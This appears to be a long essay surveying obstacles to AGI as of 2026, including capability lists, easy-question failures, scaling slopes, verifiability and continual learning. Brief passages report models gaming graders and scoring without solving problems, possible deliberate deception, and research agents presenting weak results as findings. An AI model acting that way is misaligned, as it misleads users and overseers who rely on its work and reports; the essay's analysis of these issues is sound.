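Factor analysis identifies abilities on which people differ. If every healthy adult can do something about equally well, such as recognising a cup from an odd angle, the analysis may not identify it as a separate ability. Test scores can also imply different things about a machine than about a person. A person who can solve hard equations can almost certainly count the objects in a photograph, but a model may be far better at solving the equations than at counting the objects.

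Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) raise a related doubt in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for artificial systems, and that AI has cognitive processes people lack. Their own list, drawn up at Google DeepMind, still follows human psychology. It also has ten entries, but they include attention, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition, and leave out speed. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, so a sixth of its shortfall would disappear under DeepMind's list.

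The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides AI capability into nine domains, including creativity, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. A robot's inability to tidy a kitchen counts as an obstacle on that list, but Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general AI excludes it.

Burnell and colleagues also complain that earlier efforts lack solid comparisons with people. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of the people each system beats. This would be much better than a score of 4 out of 10 for vision. However, they illustrated the method only with hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition, so a system's weakness in any of these could go undetected.

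No 2026 model has an official AGI score yet. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ARC-AGI-2 result suggests that the reasoning score would be higher now. The memory storage score would depend heavily on whether the notes that agents keep count. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. The same agent could therefore get zero under the first approach and most of the ten points under the second.

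The definition is good evidence that experts can jointly name obstacles, even when they disagree about much else. Its 33 co-authors listed abstract reasoning, intuitive physics, spatial memory, hallucinations and continual learning (learning that continues after training ends) as significant barriers, and thought these made a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Alfour was one of the co-authors, which is hard to reconcile with Conjecture's six-month limit, at least for hallucinations. The co-authors did not jointly predict when AGI would arrive. Khoja alone did so in the later article, giving a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

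### Limitations that believers in scaling still see

A model can do well on ten separate abilities and still be unable to do a job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, started from jobs. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues looked for what prevented AI from automating most cognitive labour as of September 2025. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research staff. They identified eight indicators of progress against the limitations of current systems. The institute's public summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, covers them under six headings.

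AISI mostly interviewed experts who believe that scaling LLMs will be enough to produce AGI, because it wanted to study barriers to AGI in the fairly near future. This makes the list more convincing in one respect, since people who expect scaling to work have little reason to exaggerate what is missing. But someone who thinks AI needs a body or a completely different design would have added other obstacles. AISI warned that the report does not represent the full range of expert opinion.

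**Tasks that are hard to verify.** A task is verifiable if people or programs can check its result easily and reliably, as with a proof or a piece of code with tests. Models are easier to train on such tasks because developers can reward correct results automatically. Developers can't do this for a business strategy that takes years to play out. AISI suggested that winning a competition with human judges, such as an essay prize, would be a sign of progress. The gap remains in late 2026, but its size is uncertain because the difficulty of checking results hinders measurement as well as training. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, from spring 2026, reports that the model led on most objective tests but trailed its competitors on subjective ones. This is slight evidence because it compares AI systems with each other, not with people.

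**Tasks that take people a long time.** In 2025, according to AISI, people still did better than AI on tasks longer than a few hours. AISI cited METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, and said that length was doubling about every seven months. It proposed following the trend and checking whether it holds outside software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives a newer METR figure that is faster than AISI assumed, a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. From September 2025 to December 2026, a model that began with two-hour tasks would reach almost nine hours at the seven-month rate and almost 24 at the 4.2-month rate. Coding agents already manage day-long jobs, so AISI's "few hours" is out of date. It is less certain that AI can manage jobs lasting weeks or work outside software.

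**Messy environments.** Real work involves other people, interruptions and competing priorities. AISI's examples were Project Vend, in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit, and AI Village, in which teams of agents take on challenges such as raising money for charity. More such field trials would show progress. The record in 2026 is mixed. In February, more than 100 experts reported that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in a workflow, according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security. The attack took persistence, but AISI cautioned that one can't infer from such results how AI would do against actively defended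 systems.

**Reliability.** Small errors add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). AISI also thought models were poor at judging how much they know, because they are often confident when wrong. It suggested tracking progress with existing tests of hallucination and long chains of reasoning. It added that a hallucination does not necessarily mean an ability is missing, since training may reward confident claims and some false statements may be deliberate deception. Models have become more reliable since 2025, but the problem remains.

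**Adaptability** is the ability to learn on the job, as a new employee learns how the office works and gets better at their work. AISI thought models might become more adaptable by taking in more context at once or by adjusting their own parameters. Some of its experts thought AGI was impossible without continual learning. AISI's proposed signs of progress were better scores on tests of memory over long conversations and the use of self-adjusting models outside the laboratory. Agents' notes have helped in practice, but experts disagree about whether AGI needs more than that.

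**Original insight.** Most of AISI's interviewees agreed that AI's failure to produce original ideas of scientific value was a major shortcoming. Agents that wrote scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued dull ones. AISI proposed watching for two signs of progress: AI-written papers in top journals and more AI hypotheses that hold up when tested. AI's 2026 results in mathematics go well beyond those signs. The case that AI can produce original insight is weaker in fields where checking an idea takes a laboratory or years of observation.

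Lack of original insight is the only limitation on which AISI's summary reports agreement among most of the experts, and in one major field it was overcome in about a year. These experts already expected scaling to succeed. They identified a real shortcoming, but their agreement on its importance did not indicate how long it would last.

### Failures on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google studied reliability by looking for questions that people find easy and AI gets wrong. They collected embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media, grouped such mistakes under 23 narrow abilities and wrote new questions for each ability. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's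 failure on it had to look absurd. In one picture question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% on the families when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%. The leading models evidently have these abilities but don't use them reliably.

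Independent errors would explain some of the drop from 97% to 86%, since a model that is right 97% of the time would give four right answers in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). People also make slips, so an average adult would not meet a standard of perfect consistency. Kelly and colleagues chose questions because models had failed them, so the exam cannot measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

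In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) reported significant progress on the exam over six months. That is also Conjecture's time limit, so the improvement lends its claim a little support. But one mistake by the weakest model on the panel was enough for a question to qualify, so the strongest models may have done well on many of the questions from the start. Raising a score from 90% to 97% may also be much easier than removing the last few errors, which matter most to an employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised.

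Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text, as one would expect if the models had misread the picture before reasoning about it. The 73% partly reflects how many visual questions the exam contains, but other tests have found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense (2026)* covers 24 models on 522 visual tasks and sorts 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. Misperceiving something visible in the image caused 53% of the failures, failing to infer what the image only implied caused 41%, and faulty logic caused 5%. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them did so for the same reason, which suggests a common weakness rather than quirks of one company's training. *HumanSightBench (2026)* also records consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

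Results on these tests differ on how serious the problem is. About two-thirds of first attempts at tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* failed, assuming every model attempted every task, while the best models on Google's exam got nearly everything right on a single try. Both results can be true because the tasks and the mix of models differ, but they make it hard to define the point at which AI will have overcome poor vision.

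### Where the lists agree

Vision is the clearest example of a weakness that shows up in tests but that AISI's experts did not emphasise. GPT-5 loses about ten points of its AGI score on vision, and poor vision causes most of the failures on Google's exam, but AISI's summary has no heading for it. The interviewees may have been thinking mainly of office work and research, which mostly involve text. They did emphasise long tasks, messy environments and original insight, which neither the AGI score nor Google's exam measures directly because both rely mostly on short, separate questions.

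Memory appears as a weakness in both expert opinion and test results. Cremer and Whittlestone had already included flexible memory and continual learning among their milestones, and in 2025 the same gap appeared in the views of AISI's experts and in the AGI score. Some of this agreement may come from experts reading the same papers. But a model that cannot recall yesterday's conversation fails the test regardless of what the testers have read, so the evidence for this obstacle is stronger than for most.

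The table lists the obstacles that appear on at least two of the three lists.

| Obstacle | Hendrycks and colleagues | AISI | Kelly and colleagues | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning after training | Memory storage: GPT-5 scored 0 of 10 | Adaptability | Not tested | Partly overcome. Agents keep notes, but the network normally stays fixed. |
| Confident false statements | Hallucinations: GPT-5 scored 0 of 4 | Reliability | Questions with false premises were among the failures first collected | Partly overcome. Models still state falsehoods with confidence. |
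| Inconsistency on tasks AI can do | No separate score | Reliability | 86% for the five best models when they had to be right consistently | Partly overcome. Single answers to easy questions are nearly always right. |
| Seeing accurately | Visual processing: GPT-5 scored 4 of 10 | No separate heading | 73% of wrong answers | Partly overcome. Results vary widely from test to test. |
| Everyday physics | Judging whether a video is plausible | No separate heading | 16 questions on common sense and physical reasoning | Partly overcome. Models do better with written descriptions than with images and video. |

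## Hard gap or engineering problem

Experts who accept the same test result and name the same obstacle can still disagree widely about how long it will last. For example, AI models score close to chance on IntPhys 2, the video test of everyday physics. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company published the test, thinks AI needs a different design to understand the physical world. Khoja and Hiscott also accept the poor results, but would not be surprised if ordinary development raised the scores a good deal.

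Experts disagree about whether the remaining obstacles are engineering problems or hard gaps, as Cremer's optimists and pessimists did. An engineering problem should be solvable with known methods and more effort, data or computing power, while a hard gap requires a new idea. The difference matters for forecasting because a company can plan and fund engineering, but a new idea may come next month or in thirty years. Identifying an obstacle is easier than establishing which kind it is. A failed test shows that a system lacks an ability, but finding out what it would take to add that ability requires research nobody has done yet.

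### Three grades of difficulty

Khoja and Hiscott use three grades, two of which they tie to a past advance. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering is incremental. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers did. (The Transformer is the network design behind most LLMs, and pretraining is the first long round of training on general text.)

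They put continual learning in the middle grade and everything else in the lowest. They therefore concluded in October 2025 that one standard breakthrough and a lot of regular work would be enough to reach AGI as they define it. The evidence behind the grades varies a great deal, though.

The evidence is best for visual reasoning, where test scores show a trend. On part of the SPACE test, GPT-5 scored 27 points higher in August 2025 than GPT-4o had 15 months earlier. At that rate, closing the remaining 18-point gap to the human average would take about ten more months. This forecast is crude because it rests on two scores, and the last few points on a test are often the slowest to gain. But the scores do show that the methods already in use were working. Scores on MindCube, a test of spatial memory, rose similarly between the same two models, from 38.8% to 59.7%.

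Khoja and Hiscott compared different companies' models for hallucination using SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions that a model must answer without the Internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of them. Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often, though still more often than people. If one company has reduced the problem, its competitors can presumably do the same without a new discovery. This argument is sensible, but it only suggests that other models can match Claude. A model can also hallucinate less by declining to answer more often, which doesn't help a user who needs the answer.

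The grade for world modelling, the ability to predict how the physical world behaves, rests on almost no evidence. Khoja and Hiscott had no trend to extrapolate and no company that had done well. They relied on the observation that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That may be right, but by the same reasoning any obstacle would get the lowest grade.

Obstacles are also easier to classify as hard gaps or engineering problems after someone has overcome them. Before 2024, a pessimist could have called weak reasoning a hard gap. The first reasoning models then combined trial-and-error training with step-by-step reasoning, which researchers already knew improved answers. People would still disagree about whether that combination was a new idea or good engineering.

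### The case for engineering

AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* traces almost all of deep learning's core technical innovations to a 1986 paper in *Nature*. The datasets and computers of the time were too small to show what the method could do, and other techniques took over. For more than two decades, people could reasonably have blamed the poor results of neural networks on a missing idea, when the networks mostly lacked data and computing power.

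Progress has since continued without a theory of how vision or language works. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that AI had matched people on long-standing tests of image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding. It added that many prominent claims about what AI could not do had quickly proved false, and that lasting benchmarks had become hard to create. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a smaller example, reported in R&D World, a trade magazine. One of his engineers could not get the AI to do low-level systems work, but a later version could take a design document, write the program, measure its performance and improve it. Brockman has an interest in telling such stories, but many programmers have had similar experiences.

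The usual next step is to extend the trend. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, tried this in a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who doubts that AGI is near. Demski compared GPT-1's writing in 2018 to an elementary school pupil's, GPT-3's in 2020 to a high-school student's, and GPT-4's in 2023 to an undergraduate's. At that pace, AI would soon surpass the best people in every field. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn mostly from what people have written, so progress could well stop within the human range. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as stated.

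Demski's second and better argument was that when one method began to yield smaller gains, developers added another. They added training on human ratings in 2022 and training on problems with checkable answers in 2024. If companies can find an idea of that size every couple of years, an obstacle that requires a new idea may not last much longer than an engineering problem. An audience member objected that there would always be another shortcoming that nobody had yet described. Demski answered that developers can tolerate surprises because they can fail and try again as often as they like.

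Money and talent give AI companies more attempts at a problem. Some weaknesses may persist only because nobody has made them a priority, and Khoja and Hiscott think this is true of hearing and speech. In early 2025 Sesame AI, a start-up that makes voice companions, had far better voice models than the largest AI companies, which suggests that the large companies were prioritizing other work. Money is less useful when nobody knows what to build, though it can still fund many attempts.

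AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that deep learning researchers have repeatedly proved sceptics wrong, but doubts that their record will carry over to different kinds of problem. It argues that the famous successes came in areas with a clear right answer, such as chess, Go and object recognition. In car financing, by contrast, a team of data scientists struggled even to define what their system should predict. The article underestimated how widely useful language models would become, but its distinction between tasks with and without clear answers has held up better.

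### The case for hard gaps

People who believe in hard gaps disagree about what the gap is. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks have a structural problem that more data will not fix: they often fail on things unlike their training data, which he first wrote about in 1998. He also thinks predicting sequences is only one of many things a mind does. He prefers systems that combine different methods, or specialised ones such as AlphaFold 3.

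In an October 2025 lecture covered by R&D World, Marcus also cited the disappointing releases of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that scaling was fading. That argument has held up poorly, since GPT-5.5 soon did much better than GPT-5 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The structural argument is harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any success to something similar in the training data. Marcus had not changed his mind by mid-2026. He wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI would not come this decade and was not even close.

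LeCun argues that the way language models predict text does not carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is fixed. There is no comparable list of everything a camera might show next, and most of the detail, such as how each leaf moves, is unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun wants to build world models, which would ignore such detail and predict the consequences of actions in a simplified internal description of a scene. According to the Chinese report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), he acknowledged in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do very well at code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

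The teenager has also spent some sixteen years watching the world, as LeCun would agree. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. If the child's advantage is only more and better data, companies could train existing designs on more video, and the gap would be an engineering problem. To argue that the gap is hard, LeCun must also claim that those designs cannot learn efficiently from video. His company, AMI, will test his alternative, world models. It has raised $1.03 billion, but he has given no definite date for a first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His position did not change in 2026.

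Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising member of this group. He argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that building human knowledge into AI systems holds back progress, and believers in scaling often cite it. Yet Sutton has praised Marcus for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs". R&D World calls this a reversal, and Marcus told the lecture audience much the same, but the two positions could be consistent. An LLM starts from an enormous amount of human writing, so someone who distrusts built-in human knowledge might distrust LLMs for the same reason. The praise alone does not show which new idea Sutton thinks is missing.

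Other sceptics point to a list of unsolved research problems rather than a single flaw. One such list came with the claim that LLMs had made no progress on any of its six entries: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into smaller tasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Given what coding agents now do, that claim is no longer believable for planning, at least. Data efficiency is a better example of an unsolved problem. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, began by imitating 971,000 human games. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of non-stop play, and AlphaStar then had to practise against itself for far longer.

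The most general version of the argument comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the debate with Demski. It has four steps:

1. A very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how to learn and think.
2. Evolution found such ideas through a vast search, in which it in effect tried out whole designs and kept those that grew into capable minds.
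3. People have found few of these ideas, and the ones they have are not very impressive.
4. The performance of current AI is not strong evidence that it contains the rest, because it does poorly on truly new tasks and needs far more data than people do.

Benson-Tilsen thinks language models lack a child's ability to form concepts. Children largely work out the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word to it, while language models, on this view, take over concepts that people have already formed. Benson-Tilsen therefore distrusts arguments based on the growing list of tasks that models can do. Search engines also greatly expanded what computers could display, including excellent poems, without any understanding of poetry.

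Demski agreed that the models of the time handled new problems badly and needed too much data, but doubted that either weakness was fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a person hears or reads while growing up. Some models reached roughly the level of GPT-2 after changes to their design and repeated passes over the same data. That is progress on the data problem, although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very weak by present standards. Max H, commenting on an earlier post by Benson-Tilsen, questioned how many ideas could be missing, arguing that evolution is a crude process and so can have solved only a limited number of independent, very difficult problems on the way to human intelligence.

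The argument's main weakness is that Benson-Tilsen has struggled to say what would count against it. In the comments on the earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen suggested training a model on text with every trace of angular momentum removed, then testing whether it could answer questions about the subject after a few examples. Benson-Tilsen later called this example underspecified and confused, because real concepts have long histories and it is unclear how much one would have to delete. When another commenter asked for something firmer, Benson-Tilsen named three things that AI would not do soon: produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on its own, and match the LLMs of the time with 1/300 of the training data. Benson-Tilsen still stood by the post in the same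 discussion.

AI's 2026 results in mathematics are strong evidence against both debaters' premise that it does poorly on new mathematical problems. The results don't quite meet Benson-Tilsen's condition, because proving a theorem doesn't require inventing a concept that others want to use. But a sceptic who relied on the broader premise should now be less confident.

Some obstacles do not fit either kind well. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose that AI performs unevenly because training lacks a signal for abilities that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their examples include memory for events, common sense and awareness of one's own thinking. A finished essay, for instance, contains little trace of the drafts its writer rejected. If this is right, models might learn the missing abilities through existing methods, but researchers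 would first have to work out how to collect suitable data.

### Hassabis in the middle

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until a change of role announced in August 2026. He is now chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He has worked on both scaling and new designs, and he answered the question directly in Kantrowitz's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026).

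Hassabis thought AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", likely in continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (the material a model can consider at once), and long-term reasoning and planning. He said it was not yet known whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but if pushed would bet that it would not. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI and rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He also remarked that scaling itself involves innovation, which makes hard gaps and engineering problems more difficult to tell apart than the debate suggests.

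In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years. By October he expected it in two to three, partly because of progress with AI agents, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His list of problems hardly changed, at least up to April, when he was still naming continual learning, memory and reasoning. He also admitted that some of his urgency was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. Still, his forecasts suggest that an expert can come to expect much the same obstacles to fall much sooner.

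### The slope of improvement

One way to tell the kinds apart is to measure how quickly errors fall as computing power grows. In many cases the relationship is roughly a power law:

error ∝ C^(−α)

Here C is computing power, and α is the slope, which measures how much extra computing power helps. To halve the error, C must grow by a factor k, where k^(−α) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/α). To cut the error to a tenth, C must grow by a factor of 10^(1/α).

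| α | Computing power to halve errors | Computing power to cut errors to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | About 2,200 times |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | About 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the cost rises in proportion to computing power. At α = 0.3, a run with half the errors would cost about $1 billion, which a large company can afford. At α = 0.05, it would cost about $100 trillion, close to what the world economy produces in a year. Scaling could overcome both obstacles in principle, but in practice the second one needs a new idea. If computing power grew fourfold every year, errors would halve in about 20 months at α = 0.3 and in ten years at α = 0.05.

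The right-hand column matters most for reliability. Going from 90% to 99% correct means cutting errors to a tenth, and reaching 99.9% means doing so again. Even with the steepest slope in the table, each step takes about 2,200 times as much computing power as the one before.

The slope for a particular obstacle is hard to measure in practice. Khoja and Hiscott's scores for visual reasoning improve over time, but OpenAI changed both its training methods and the amount of computing power between GPT-4o and GPT-5. When scores are close to guessing, as on IntPhys 2, there is no slope to measure, and nobody can tell whether improvement is about to begin. A curve can also flatten later. Marcus compares scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend of ever more transistors on a chip, which held for decades and then ran out. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*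 quotes Hassabis as saying that the gains from scaling are "a bit less" than at the start.

The slope can also mislead in the other direction, because it depends on the method as well as the obstacle. Reasoning models changed the slope for mathematics, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier curve. A very shallow slope is good evidence that present methods won't be enough, but it doesn't show how long a better method will take to find.

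### Whether anyone can check the answer

Progress has been fastest on verifiable tasks because they suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. Every attempt needs a score, so scoring has to be fast and cheap. It also has to be accurate, because the model will learn whatever earns the reward, including ways to score well without solving the problem.

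Demski describes the history of LLM training as a series of rising limits. A model that only imitates text can become about as good as the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises the limit to how well people can judge answers, and people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. Automatic checking raises it again for any task that a computer can grade, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. How much carries over is one of the main disputes between the two camps.

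Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, concludes that the more verifiable a job is, the easier it is to automate. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (2026) describes his argument and adds that rumours of a "universal verifier", which would let OpenAI use this kind of training in every field, had not yet led to anything concrete.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is an experiment that all three worked on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further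 credit for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They tested ideas on small datasets that they had built by hand or generated artificially, then presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

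This is good evidence of a gap between doing research and judging what research is worth doing. It is much weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing that would take at least two measurements at different times. There were only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and developers have released stronger models since. Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with a plain "No", based on early evidence from a different test. This makes it less likely that the result was due to two unlucky topics.

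Verifiability doesn't predict everything. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures on the company's internal work. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Code is the standard example of a verifiable task, so something other than checking must be holding the agents back. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The job has many messy steps but a clear end point, since the app is either in the store or not, and tasks like it somewhat blur the boundary between verifiable and open-ended.

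Training on checkable results may also cause problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits a model that has learned to satisfy a scorer. Benson-Tilsen argues that the tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest for people to check, so observers see AI at its best and may overestimate how well it does on other tasks.

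A task can also change category without any change in the model. If somebody built a reliable automatic judge of research proposals, developers could train models to choose good research questions. An open-ended task is therefore beyond one particular training method, but it doesn't necessarily require a new theory of intelligence.

### Changing the format of the question

If a model fails a puzzle in one format but solves it in another, it can probably reason about the puzzle and fails for some other reason. Khoja and Hiscott use this to argue that models' remaining trouble with visual puzzles comes from poor perception. They cite the IQ puzzles that models solve better from written descriptions, and an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. Models did much worse on the larger versions, although a person would hardly notice the difference. GPT-5.5's later success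 on ARC-AGI-2 fits their view that no new theory of reasoning was needed.

A better score on a written description of a puzzle does not prove that the model's problem was perception, because whoever wrote the description has already solved part of the puzzle. They had to decide what the shapes in the grid are and which of their features matter, and that may be the hardest part. Enlarging a puzzle also gives the model a longer input to process, so the drop in score could come from trouble with length as well as from poor perception.

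People also interpret sensitivity to format in opposite ways. Khoja and Hiscott find it reassuring because they take it to mean that the reasoning is sound. Hassabis considers it a shortcoming that current systems can fail at elementary things when a question is posed slightly differently, and Marcus could cite the same failures as proof that a model never grasped the idea. The kind of change can help decide between these interpretations. If a model succeeds when a new format makes the puzzle easier to see, that suggests its earlier failure was one of perception. If the two versions differ only in wording and are equally easy to read, perception cannot explain the failure, and Marcus has the stronger argument.

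Even a clear result, such as showing that a model reasons well but sees badly, may only move the obstacle from reasoning to vision, where LeCun thinks the hard gap is. These tests give Khoja and Hiscott very little help with world modelling, the obstacle where they need it most, because scores are near guessing and show no rate of improvement. Developers could train models on millions of simulated videos, since whoever makes a video knows whether it breaks the laws of physics, but a model might learn the simulator's quirks instead of the physics. Describing the video in words would not help much either, because a sentence saying that a ball rolled behind a screen and never came out already picks out what the model was supposed to notice.

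## Continual learning, an obstacle on which experts openly disagree

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to overcome every obstacle on their list except continual learning, which they thought required a breakthrough. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after training ends, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it lacks this ability. Several prominent people have given dates for when they expect AI to have it, so one can start to compare their forecasts with what happened.

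In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent probably more than a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, which he found impressive, but they did not improve over time as his human editors did. A model would pick up his taste partway through a session and lose it when the session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong.

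### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Developers adjust a model's parameters, also called weights, during training and then release a fixed copy, so nothing a user says changes the weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is reading notes that the software saved in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

One reason to keep a model's weights fixed is that new training tends to damage old knowledge, but there would be other reasons even if it didn't. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the main drawback of learning in use as the loss of certification. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact file, and an update replaces it with a file that nobody has tested. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust a model that works today as it did yesterday,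 but one that kept learning might behave differently for different users. Transformer adds that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist.

A company might therefore have a working method and not use it in a product, so the products on sale are only a rough guide to what research has achieved.

### How new training erases old knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A hypothetical network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, is enough to show how it happens. It takes two numbers, multiplies the first by *a* and the second by *b*, and adds the results.

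1. Both parameters start at 0. In the first task, the network should answer 10 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Training raises both parameters equally, to *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, and the answer is now right.
2. In the second task, the network should answer 0 when the inputs are 2 and 1. It currently answers 2 × 5 + 5 = 15.
3. Training on the second task lowers both parameters. It lowers *a* twice as far as *b*, because the first input is twice as large and so contributed twice as much to the error. Training stops at *a* = −1 and *b* = 2, which give −2 + 2 = 0.
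4. Back on the first task, the network answers −1 + 2 = 1 instead of 10.

The network could have learned both tasks, since *a* = −10 and *b* = 20 solve both. Training on the second task alone did not find those values because nothing in the data penalised mistakes on the first. Alternating between the tasks would eventually have found them. Developers can likewise keep an LLM from forgetting by mixing old data into the new, but this is slow and expensive when the old data is a large part of the Internet.

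O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting in Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters. They trained it on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some versions of the model saw each fact as the same sentence in two formats. Others saw 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They then asked the models new questions about the first 19 facts. The versions trained on repeated sentences got 1% right, and those trained on varied examples got 46%.

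In a follow-up experiment, how well the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught it later ones. After learning ten more facts, it could still answer between 44% and 48% of questions about the original fact if the later training was varied, but under 10% if it was repetitive. Varying the examples of the original fact made no clear difference. Forgetting was also incomplete. Even when a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training.

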